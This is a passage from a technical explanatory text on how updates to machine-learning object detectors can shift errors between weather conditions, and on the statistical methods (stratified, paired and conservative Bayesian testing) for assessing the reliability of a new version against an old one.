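Detection of rare objects can get worse in the same way as detection in rare weather. A developer might take a detector trained on many kinds of object and fine-tune it on the few kinds that the product has to name. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured how many objects of the other kinds were still covered by at least one of the detector's 300 highest-ranked boxes, whatever name the detector gave them. Across four architectures and three applications, accuracy on the chosen kinds rose, while coverage of the others fell by 5 to 63 percentage points when a box had to fit the object closely to count.

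In OWLv2, the worst-affected detector, coverage of objects not chosen for fine-tuning fell from 90% before fine-tuning to 38% afterwards. The ordinary test set couldn't reveal the loss because it contained none of these other objects. In one comparison, two fine-tuning methods gave the same accuracy on the chosen objects, but their coverage of the other objects differed by 11 points. For an obstacle detector, the other objects could include those it most needs to find, such as a fallen ladder or loose cargo.

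Moving the fine-tuned network a quarter of the way back towards the original recovered some of the coverage in every case that Bui and colleagues tried. This needed no further training and lowered accuracy on the chosen objects by at most 2.5 points, but a developer would have to measure coverage first to know that a repair was necessary.

### Accuracy at the expense of robustness

An update can also move errors from ordinary inputs to disturbed ones. Researchers often test this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make the network fail. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) used networks that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks on small photographs. In one update, Angioni's team replaced an old network with a more robust one, either unchanged or after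 further training.

| Version | Errors on ordinary images | Errors on attacked images | Attacked images that only the old network withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 14.7% | 41.6% | – |
| Replacement, unchanged | 12.9% | 40.7% | 6.3% |
| Replacement after focal distillation | 6.8% | 66.1% | 26.1% |
| Replacement after robustness-preserving training | 11.3% | 40.5% | 6.0% |

With focal distillation, the imitation method described earlier, negative flips on ordinary images fell from 3.3% to 1.2% and the error rate nearly halved. But this training used only undisturbed images, and the network lost much of its resistance to attack, which led to new errors on attacked images.

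The weighted sum of these error rates is lower for the distilled network than for the unchanged replacement only if attacked images are less than about 19% of the total. Almost any camera in ordinary use would meet that condition. But someone trying to cause an accident can choose the inputs, which makes the share in normal traffic irrelevant.

The fourth version in the table uses Angioni and colleagues' method, which trains on attacked images and gives extra weight to those that the old network withstood. This version kept the robustness but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Even when they simply replaced a network with a more robust one, the new network failed on some attacked images that the old one had withstood. These made up roughly 2% to 6% of all test images.

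These figures show that accuracy on clean images can improve greatly while performance on altered versions of the same images gets much worse. They can't predict performance in bad weather, because fog and darkness aren't chosen to target a network's weak points as an attacker's alterations are.

### Limited capacity, and gains that carry over

A small network may not be able to learn every condition well, so improving it in one could make it worse in another. Balestriero and colleagues cite evidence that pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller and faster, does the most harm to under-represented features. *TTA-DAME* uses a separate detector for night images so that its main detector can specialize in daytime weather.

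But capacity apparently wasn't the limit in Muralidhara and colleagues' experiment, where one network trained on everything did better than five specialists of the same size. In the drone experiment, the loss of accuracy in clear air could have come from limited capacity or from too little training, because the training schedule stayed the same length when the foggy images were added.

A comparison of detectors of different sizes suggests that extra capacity usually helps in all conditions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in other weather. The detectors included YOLOv8n, a small network; YOLOv8m, a medium-sized network of the same design; and YOLO11m, a medium-sized network of a newer design.

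| Test condition | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8m | YOLO11m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 60.2 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Fog | 60.8 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| Rain | 42.5 | 50.5 | 51.7 |
| Snow | 46.1 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| Night | 25.6 | 31.6 | 31.7 |

The medium network scored 5 to 8 points higher than the small one in every condition, although neither had trained on fog, rain, snow or darkness. The two image collections differ in more than weather, which may be why fog appears no harder than a clear day.

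In *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too. This held for everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and across architectures, training settings and amounts of data. On this evidence, a network that halves its misses in clear air will probably miss less in fog too, so the update in the invented example at the start of this section would be unusual.

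The pattern is a tendency across many models, so it doesn't guarantee that any one update will be safe. Miller and colleagues themselves found weaker relationships for some artificial image corruptions and medical images of tissue. Kirichenko and colleagues list several later counterexamples, including work by Richards and colleagues in which gains on ImageNet came with larger accuracy gaps between parts of the world.

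A better model also may not improve results for small groups of objects. Switching from YOLOv8m to YOLO11m raised the scores for all four types of road user in fog and rain. In snow and at night, it raised them for cars and people but lowered them for buses and trucks. At night, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average hardly changed.

The largest of these falls was for trucks at night, from 8.0 to 5.7. The test contained only 22 such trucks, and both networks found five of them, the same number as the small network. The score must therefore have fallen because of false alarms or poorer confidence rankings. The difference could easily be chance, especially as each network was trained only once. The results are too weak to show whether the newer design is worse for trucks at night.

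Transfer is most likely to fail when the developer changes the network to suit one condition or a narrow set of objects, as in the fine-tuning experiments. Fine-tuning on varied data can help transfer instead. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) fine-tuned a general-purpose YOLOv8 detector on driving images from four types of route in fog, rain, snow and several kinds of light, using labels from SAM3, a much larger model.

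The average score rose from 34.2 to 50.2. On motorways in fog it rose 28.7 points, from 16.8 to about 45.5. The scores also became slightly more even across conditions, with the standard deviation falling from 10.7 to 10.0. But Gohari and colleagues tested each combination of route and condition on only 30 images, which came from the same drives as the training data. The gains may be smaller on roads the detector wasn't trained on.

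### When one error does more harm than another

The weighted sum treats every failure as equally bad. To compare harm, the analyst has to add a severity term:

expected harm = Σ w_c · f_c · h_c

Here h_c is the average harm from a failure in condition c. Suppose that, out of every million demands, a car's old detector misses 20 pedestrians by day and 5 at night. A new version misses 10 by day and 9 at night, so total misses fall from 25 to 19. But if a daytime miss does one unit of harm and a night miss does three, perhaps because the driver is less likely to see the pedestrian and brake, total harm rises from 35 units to 37. The new version does more total harm whenever a night miss is more than two and a half times as harmful as a daytime one.

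Misses and false alarms need separate terms in this sum, and bad weather seems mainly to cause misses. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found in tests on drone images that bad weather tended to lower the scores of real objects below the detection threshold and didn't create false alarms. A threshold chosen in good weather will then be too high in bad weather. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's threshold so that it missed 20% of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night.

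Lowering the threshold could bring the night miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then raised between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Requiring confirmation over several images would probably remove only the scattered false alarms. On a separate set of images of fog, rain, snow and sand, the same correction produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A fixed limit on misses can therefore be practical in one condition but not in another.

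Taylor and colleagues propose choosing the exchange rate directly. Let λ be the number of false alarms that the designer would accept to avoid one miss, and let p be the probability that a detection is real. Discarding the detection has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Keeping it is better when:

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the system should keep any detection with at least a 10% chance of being real. This rule depends on accurate probabilities, which Taylor and colleagues estimate with a second learned model. If those estimates are too low in fog, the system will discard real objects there, and errors will move between conditions again.

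### Evidence from the road

In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) compared the pedestrian crash rates of US cars with and without automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians. The rate was about 27% lower in cars with the system. The reduction was roughly a third both in daylight and on lit roads after dark, but Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark.

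The average therefore included a condition, darkness, in which the system apparently had no effect. Darkness is also dangerous, and Shapiro and colleagues estimate that 50% of road deaths occur at night. Speed may explain part of the difference, because unlit roads often have higher speed limits and Cicchino also found no benefit where the limit was 50 mph or more. The study compared cars that had the system with cars that didn't, so it can't show whether any particular update moved errors from day to night. Buyers of equipped cars may also drive differently, and a count of pedestrian crashes leaves out needless braking.

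In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Tesla had stopped fitting radar to new cars of these models the year before. The complaints alone can't establish whether that change made unexpected braking more common, because their number also depends on publicity and on how many cars are in use, and the software was changing during the same period.

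The link to an update was much clearer in October 2021, when Tesla sent a new version of its driver-assistance software to a group of test users. Some of their cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. Tesla withdrew the version and recalled 11,704 cars. According to its recall report, a communication fault between two onboard chips had made the video networks run inconsistently, which led to wrong estimates of other vehicles' speeds. The update would have caused needless braking even if the networks had been more accurate than before.

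A comparison of crash or complaint rates before and after an update combines the effects of everything that changed. The developer may have altered the networks, the post-processing and the braking rules in one release, while the weather, the routes and the number of cars also changed. A recall report can identify the fault, as Tesla's did, but it doesn't usually give the failure rate in each condition before and after the update, or count the accidents that the update prevented. Recalls are also more likely for faults that people notice. Drivers complain when a car brakes for no reason, but they may never learn that it failed to detect a pedestrian they saw themselves.

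## Measuring failure rates condition by condition

Crash and complaint records seldom reveal how often a network fails in each condition, so the developer has to find out by testing. The simplest test is a long run of demands without a failure. The developer chooses its length N so that a component exactly at the limit, failing on a proportion q of independent demands, would have only a small chance α of passing:

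(1 − q)ᴺ = α

The taxiing system's limit is 2 missed signs in 10,000. With α set to 5%, this makes N about 15,000, as in the earlier calculation for new misses. Passing then gives 95% confidence that the component meets the target, meaning that one that didn't would pass at most one time in 20.

Nuclear engineers use the same kind of test. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) cites Sizewell B, a British power station whose reactor protection system was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure per 1,000 demands. If such a system fails during the test, engineers correct the software and restart the count.

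A rule that allows no failures doesn't suit a learned component. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, notes that developers can't trace a network's wrong answer to a faulty line of code, and that some wrong answers will always remain. A network with half the permitted failure rate would pass the 15,000-demand test only 22% of the time. The developer can decide beforehand to allow a few failures, but the test must then be longer.

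| Failures allowed | Demands needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 2 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 57% |
| 10 | 84,800 | 77% |

All these figures are averages over the whole operational profile. If a condition accounts for 0.1% of signs, only about 15 of the 15,000 will come from it. Even if the component finds all 15, we can claim only that it misses fewer than 18% of signs in that condition.

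### Testing rare conditions separately

In stratified testing, the developer decides how many tests to run in each condition, then weights the results by the operational profile. Suppose dense fog at dusk makes up 0.1% of the profile, and the developer wants it to add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the overall miss rate. The miss rate in that fog can then be as high as 10%, because 10% of 0.1% is 1 in 10,000. If the component detects all 29 signs tested in that fog, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate there is no higher than 10%. Collecting signs at random, the developer would need about 29,000 to get 29 in that fog.

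The saving is smaller than it looks, because fog is now allotted half the target. Showing that all other conditions stay within the remaining half takes about 30,000 demands instead of 15,000. Allotting fog a twentieth of the target requires less testing overall. Its miss rate must then be below 1%, which takes 299 foggy signs to show, but the other conditions need only about 15,750 demands.

Making many such claims at once raises the chance that at least one is false. Suppose there are 20 conditions, each with a limit of 10% and a test of 29 demands. A component that fails 10% of the time in every condition has a 62% chance of passing at least one of the tests. This matters if the developer can keep the conditions that pass and drop the others from the operational design domain. To hold the chance of any false claim to 5%, the developer can divide the 5% among the 20 conditions, which raises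 each test from 29 demands to 57.

If the component has to pass in all 20 conditions before release, the division is unnecessary, because a component that is over the limit in even one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing. But good components can fail too. A component with a true failure rate of 1% in every condition, a tenth of the limit, has only a 0.3% chance of passing all 20 tests. Allowing up to three failures per condition raises that chance to 86% but requires 76 demands per condition.

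The number of conditions also grows quickly when factors are combined. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light and five types of airport make 100 combinations, which require 7,600 demands at 76 each. Some combinations, such as snow at dawn at a desert airport, may rarely occur.

### An estimate for each condition

Where tests are scarce, an assessor can still estimate the failure rate and its uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose doing this with test recordings or with data from shadow mode, in which a component runs in real vehicles but controls nothing. They first split the operational design domain by features such as rain, wind and time of day. Three features with two values each give eight conditions, and the method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each one.

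The assessor then counts successes and failures in each condition and updates two numbers:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (demands + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (demands + 2)

This is a Bayesian update that starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. In a simulation with eight conditions and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 demands and stayed less certain for conditions that came up less often.

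Herd and colleagues also applied the method to a YOLOv12 detector, using the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. Recall is the share of people in the images that the detector found.

| Condition | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
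| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

Only 22 of the 24,650 people, or about 0.09%, appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector had missed all 22, its pooled recall would have dropped by only 0.02 percentage points. With so few people, the true recall in this fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Even the top of that range is well below 65%, so the weakness is probably real, although people in the same photograph are not independent tests. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting the detector's use in these conditions or collecting more data on them.

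They also combine the estimates into one overall figure, weighted by how often each condition occurs. For people, the combined recall equals the pooled recall, because the weights come from the same images. The uncertainty is about 21 times higher because it includes doubt about the poorly tested conditions and about how common each condition is. On their scale, that corresponds to a range about 4.6 times as wide.

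The starting assumption matters little where there is plenty of data. Changing it from very pessimistic to very optimistic moved the clear-day estimate by less than 0.001 and the fog estimate from 0.22 to 0.28. The test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The estimated recall for such trucks is 0.33, which comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

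Wrong labels for weather or light can do much more damage. If the system is unsure of the condition, the method splits the result between conditions, so a failure that is 80% likely to have happened in rain adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count. To simulate labels that are simply wrong, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into other conditions. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of results of their own, changed moderately, while the fog estimate rose visibly after even small errors.

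They conclude that wrong labels mostly make the conditions look alike and don't create false confidence. Under their formulas, fog seems to be an exception. Mislabeling just 1% of the clear-day results as fog would raise the fog estimate from 0.25 to 0.51 and cut its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. A developer would wrongly conclude that the detector works better in fog and that there is more evidence for its performance.

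### When the mix in use differs from the mix in testing

A developer who has results for each condition can reweight them for a different operational profile. In Wiesbrock's example, a network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so either tester could weight the separate cat and dog results by that ratio and get an accuracy of 90.7% for Germany. The proportions are harder to determine for something as complicated as a railway line. Wiesbrock proposes a structured description of the domain in which engineers enter how common each feature is and how features depend on one another. Software then fills in the remaining probabilities and uses them to draw representative test cases.

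Bishop and Povyakalo ask how far a failure-free test can support a claim when the proportions turn out to be wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of demand class i in real use and nᵢ the number of tests it received. If no test failed, the probability of failure on demand is, with confidence 1 − α, at most:

largest value of (pᵢ / nᵢ) · ln(1/α)

The formula is for the worst case, where all the failures are in the class that had the fewest tests for its share of real use. Because it covers every class at once, the developer doesn't have to divide the target or the 5% among them. When the tests match real use, it gives the ordinary result for a failure-free test.

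Their example has 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class, whose expected share is 0.2%. If the expected shares are right, the 95% bound is 1 failure in 1,000. If the rare class's share is actually 10.2%, the formula gives a bound of about 51 in 1,000, and an exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000. Another 300 tests in that class would lower the worst case for a shift of this size to 2.2 in 1,000. With 300 extra tests in every class, 1,500 in total, the original bound would still hold if any one class's share rose by ten percentage points.

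For the taxiing aircraft, suppose 15 of the 15,000 test signs are in dense fog and the system finds every sign. At an airport where 1% of signs are seen in such fog instead of 0.1%, the bound rises from 2 in 10,000 to about 20 in 10,000. Testing 135 more foggy signs, which adds less than 1% to the total, would keep the original bound valid there. A few extra tests in rare conditions can therefore protect against an uncertain profile, provided the developer can find those conditions to test in.

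### Dividing the domain into much smaller cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, take the weighted sum much further by dividing the space of possible inputs into tiny cells. They estimate the probability of a wrong answer on a random input in four steps:

1. They make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two known inputs with different correct answers, so that each cell should have only one correct answer.
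2. They estimate how often real inputs fall in each cell, by smoothing the distribution of collected data.
3. They test many slightly altered inputs in each cell and count the wrong answers.
4. They multiply each cell's failure rate by its frequency, add the results and calculate a confidence bound.

In a two-dimensional example with 62,500 cells, the average failure rate per cell was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by frequency raised the average to 0.49%, because the data were densest near the boundary between the two classes, where the network made most of its mistakes.

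Images have far too many dimensions for this, so Dong and colleagues compress them with another neural network, estimate frequencies in the compressed form, and test a random sample of small regions around real images. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. For the robot, training against adversarial inputs cut the average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the loss of ordinary accuracy could outweigh the gain in robustness. The method can detect this because it counts both ordinary errors and failures of robustness.

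The method is weakest in cells that contain no labelled data. It treats the network's own majority answer there as correct, so a network that is consistently wrong throughout a cell gets a perfect score for it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest paying people to label more cells. The problem may help explain why the network in the two-dimensional example had an error rate of 1.8% on ordinary test data, almost four times the method's estimate. The calculated upper bound was 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, because it accounted for sampling error but not for uncertainty about the assumptions. The method also needs data that follow the operational profile, which training data often don't.

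### Pai's 26,393 images

Pai's figure for the sign detector comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of independent images, ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the chance that the difference exceeds ε. Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, which is half the gap between the required test result of 0.1 and the tolerable miss rate of 0.124. These values require 26,393 images, and halving ε would quadruple that number.

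The number is pessimistic because the inequality has to hold for any distribution of results, including the most variable one, which comes from a network that is wrong half the time. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could give a smaller number. For a network that misses about 10% of images, the approximation gives roughly 6,800.

In another respect, the number is optimistic, because the images come from only about 2,200 signs. Even if the system confirmed every sign, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 14 in 10,000, seven times the target.

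### Running both versions on the same inputs

To find out whether an update is an improvement, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same signs. Updates A and B in the earlier example both cut the number of misses from 100 to 80 in 10,000 signs. If each version had its own set of 10,000 signs, the difference of 20 would have a margin of error of about ±26 and could easily be chance. With the same signs for both, any sign that both versions find or both miss cancels out. The improvement and its approximate 95% margin are then:

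(corrected misses − new misses) ± 1.96 · √(corrected misses + new misses)

For update A, which corrects 30 misses and adds 10, this gives a net reduction of 20 ± 12 misses, a clear improvement. For update B, which corrects 90 and adds 70, it gives 20 ± 25, so B might be no better than the old version. For the same net reduction, an update that causes fewer negative flips is therefore also easier to prove worthwhile.

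Paired testing also reduces labelling. The developer can run both versions on hours of unlabelled recordings and ask people to check only the images where the answers differ. This finds new false alarms and new misses, but not the signs that both versions miss. The developer therefore still needs a fully labelled test to measure the failure rate. For a system that steers or brakes, a recording also can't show how the scene would have changed if the new version had acted differently.

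The two versions may disagree on very few signs within one condition. If they were equally good in fog, five disagreements would all go against the new version about 3% of the time, so five new misses and no corrections is about the least evidence that could show it is worse. Showing that it isn't worse takes more data. If there are no new misses on 29 foggy signs, the developer can rule out only a new-miss rate above 10%. A difference may fail to reach statistical significance just because the test included too few foggy signs.

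### Tests that are not independent

All the test sizes above depend on independent demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which failures can cluster. It has two parameters, the probability of failure on demand, x, and the chance λ that another failure comes straight after a failure. The chance of getting through n demands without one is:

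(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, this is the ordinary formula. If a system misses exactly 2 signs in 10,000 and λ is 0.9, its misses come in runs of ten on average, perhaps because fog settles over an airport for an afternoon. Such a system would pass the 15,000-sign test 74% of the time instead of 5%. When λ is 1, every later demand has the same result as the first, so a system that fails on 1% of demands has a 99% chance of passing, however long the test.

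Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who mostly believes the tests are independent but gives a 5% chance to positive correlation. They calculate the lowest confidence in the target that is consistent with those beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this lower bound rises at first, then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that the tests are too easy or that the testers are missing failures. The assessor can avoid this worst case by finding evidence against the last two explanations.

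Frames from one drive are related, so driving datasets contain far fewer independent samples than frames. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a lidar detector that discards detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. They set the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether the share of wrong detections among those kept was still within their target limits in another, such as rain. When they counted every frame as an independent test, the data showed that the detector sometimes exceeded the limits in rain and at long distances. Neither of the two public datasets they used, KITTI and nuScenes, was large enough to show that the detector met any of the limits when they counted recorded sequences instead of frames.

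When Patel and Jung counted frames, some thresholds met the limit in the new condition, but only by discarding most of the correct detections too. Because a detector can avoid wrong detections by discarding everything, they ask developers to report, with every such result, the share of correct detections kept.

### Conditions nobody listed

A stratified test covers only the conditions someone thought to list. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate leaves out any condition missing from their list. A stratified test can also miss a higher failure rate in a smaller group within a condition, such as people in dark clothing at night.

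A random sample from real use gives some protection against unlisted conditions, because they appear in it at their natural rate. A sample of 15,000 independent signs has a 95% chance of including at least one from any given condition that makes up 2 in 10,000 signs. A rarer condition could easily be absent, but even if the system missed every sign in it, that would add less than 2 in 10,000 to the overall miss rate. The developer therefore has reason to keep a random sample as well as the targeted tests. This works only if the sample represents future use, and it would not include a new type of sign introduced after the test.

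### Very low failure rates

Testing can confirm a target failure rate of 2 in 10,000, but confirming aviation's limits for serious failures would take too long. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours of testing with no failures, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ takes three billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that a Bayesian calculation doesn't remove the difficulty. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a system and then observes t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is:

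t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the assessor would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop about 114 years. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would shorten the test, but an assessor who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of lasting a million must more or less have believed it already.

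Fixing faults found during testing also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew about 3.6-fold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A bad correction can introduce a new fault of any severity, so developers have to run the corrected program for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one. Retraining a network makes this problem worse because it can change the network's answers to many inputs at once.

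Littlewood and Strigini see more promise in designing the larger system so that no single computer needs such a low failure rate. For example, British nuclear guidance at the time capped the reliability credited to safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate safety system.

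## Using an old version's safety record to support an improved one

Suppose a component may fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free demands. Formally, the result applies only to the version tested, so an updated version needs a new test. A developer who released a new version every month would need about 360,000 test demands a year.

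The numbers are much larger for self-driving cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate of fatal crashes is no higher than that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component as a new version, so the mileage count would restart after each major retraining.

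The old version may have run safely for years by then. That record is still relevant to a slightly different version, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But they sometimes do, so an assessor needs a way to decide how much weight to give the old record.

### "Proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent"

A "proven in use" argument supports a safety claim with a record of successful service. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), IEC 61508 accepts such a record only if it comes from an identical system used under identical conditions. Under that rule, a network's service record can't support such an argument for a retrained version.

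Other rules compare the new system with the old one. French railway law requires that a change leave safety "globally at least equivalent" to what it was before. The US Food and Drug Administration simplifies approval for medical devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody appeared to have put such ideas into mathematical form or worked out what they imply for an assessment.

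To do that, let X_A be the old version's probability of failure on demand and X_B the new version's. The assessor knows neither exactly. Confidence in improvement, written φ, is the probability they assign to the new version being no worse:

φ = P(X_B ≤ X_A)

A "proven in use" argument for an unchanged system in a new environment has the same form, with A and B standing for the two environments. The assessor must then combine φ with the test results for both versions to work out how confident to be that X_B is within the required bound.

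### Conservative Bayesian inference

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior distribution, which spreads probability over every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. The choice of prior matters little if the tests produce many failures, but safety tests usually produce few or none, so the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Assessors often choose the prior's shape to make the calculation easy.

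In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors would give.

Take a single component with a required bound p of 1 in 10,000. Its developers aimed for a stricter engineering goal ε of 1 in 100,000, and the assessor is 80% confident that they reached it. In the worst prior, this 80% sits exactly at the goal and the other 20% sits just above the required bound. A component just above the bound is unacceptable, but it is also more likely to pass a test than any worse component, so this doubt is the hardest to remove. Writing θ for the assessor's confidence in the goal, the lowest confidence after n failure-free demands is:

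θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A component at the goal has a 90% chance of handling 10,000 demands without failing, and one just above the bound has a 37% chance. If the component handles them all without failing, the assessor's confidence rises from 80% to 91%.

The result can be more or less demanding than a standard test. In the self-driving example, Zhao and colleagues set a goal of one-hundredth of the human rate of fatal crashes. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with 275 million in a standard test. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

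### Bringing in the old version

Littlewood and colleagues were the first to extend the method to two systems. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before the new system is tested, its expected failure probability could be as high as 11%, because these beliefs don't rule out that it always fails. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the worst case falls to about 1.04 in 1,000.

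However, no number of further tests can bring the worst case below 1 in 1,000, because both systems might fail at exactly that rate. Littlewood and colleagues got past this limit by assuming some chance that the old system was perfect. With a 50% chance of perfection, 10,000 failure-free tests reduced the worst case to 3.7 in 100,000. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) also starts from some confidence that the system is free of faults. This assumption suits a simple monitor but not a learned component, which will always get some inputs wrong.

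Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new one, which can seem cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old system has a 90% chance of failing once in 100,000 demands and a 10% chance of failing once in 100. If the new system had the same distribution, a thousand failure-free tests would almost rule out the second possibility, and its expected failure rate would be about 1 in 100,000. But the new system might be better than the old one only in the bad case, failing once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 100. A system with that lower failure rate would often pass all 1,000 tests, so the tests would do less to rule out the bad case, and the expected failure rate after them would be almost five times higher.

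### When the new version can fail only where the old one did

Some designs guarantee that a new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues consider a safety system to which engineers add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safe action. The combined system fails to act only if both parts fail to act, so it can fail only on demands that also defeated the old system. If U_A and U_B are the sets of demands on which the old and new versions fail, then U_B is a subset of U_A, and:

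P(new fails) = Σ P(x) over U_B ≤ Σ P(x) over U_A = P(old fails)

This holds even if nobody knows which demands are in either set or how often they arise, so a change in the operational profile can't reverse it. Adding the monitor could introduce a design fault, so a little doubt remains. The guarantee covers only failures to act. A monitor that can apply a car's brakes may prevent some collisions but also cause needless braking.

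Retraining breaks the subset condition, because each negative flip belongs to U_B but not to U_A. The new version is then no worse than the old one only if the demands it has corrected are at least as common in use as those it has started to get wrong. Whether this is true can vary between airports. The subset condition also has to hold for the whole system. A retrained network that gets new images wrong could still satisfy it under the 6-of-12 rule, as long as the new system doesn't miss any sign the old one confirmed.

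A developer can restore the condition for misses by keeping the old version running alongside the new one and raising an alert if either confirms a sign. The developer then needs to make a separate safety case for false alarms.

### How a longer safety record can lower confidence

If the subset condition doesn't hold, the assessor may have only a probability that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues found that this can have a strange effect. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that each version meets the goal of 1 in 100,000, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. The new version has handled 10,000 demands without a failure. Their formula then gives these lowest confidences that it meets the bound of 1 in 10,000:

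| Failure-free demands on the old version | Lowest confidence in the new version |
|---|---|
| None | 90.8% |
| 1 | 89.6% |
| 10,000 | 91.9% |
| 22,000 | 92.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.4% |
| 300,000 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The old version's record raises confidence in the new version slightly at first, but after about 22,000 demands, further success lowers it. The assessor's beliefs allow a 10% chance that the old version is almost perfect while the new one is just above the bound. An old version exactly at the goal would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million demands without a failure, while an almost perfect one would nearly always do so. A million successes are therefore strong evidence that the old version is almost perfect, and in the worst prior, an almost perfect old version is always paired with an inadequate new one.

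The small drop after the first demand has a similar cause. The worst prior also gives some probability to an old version that always fails, paired with a new one that meets the goal. The old version's first success rules out this pair, which removes some of the probability that the new version meets the goal.

Zhao and colleagues found that even modest doubt about improvement can greatly increase the number of test miles a new version needs. In their self-driving example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no new miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. Without the old record, it would need only 69 million if the assessor were 90% confident that it met the engineering goal. In the two-version calculation, the assessor states that belief only for the old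 version.

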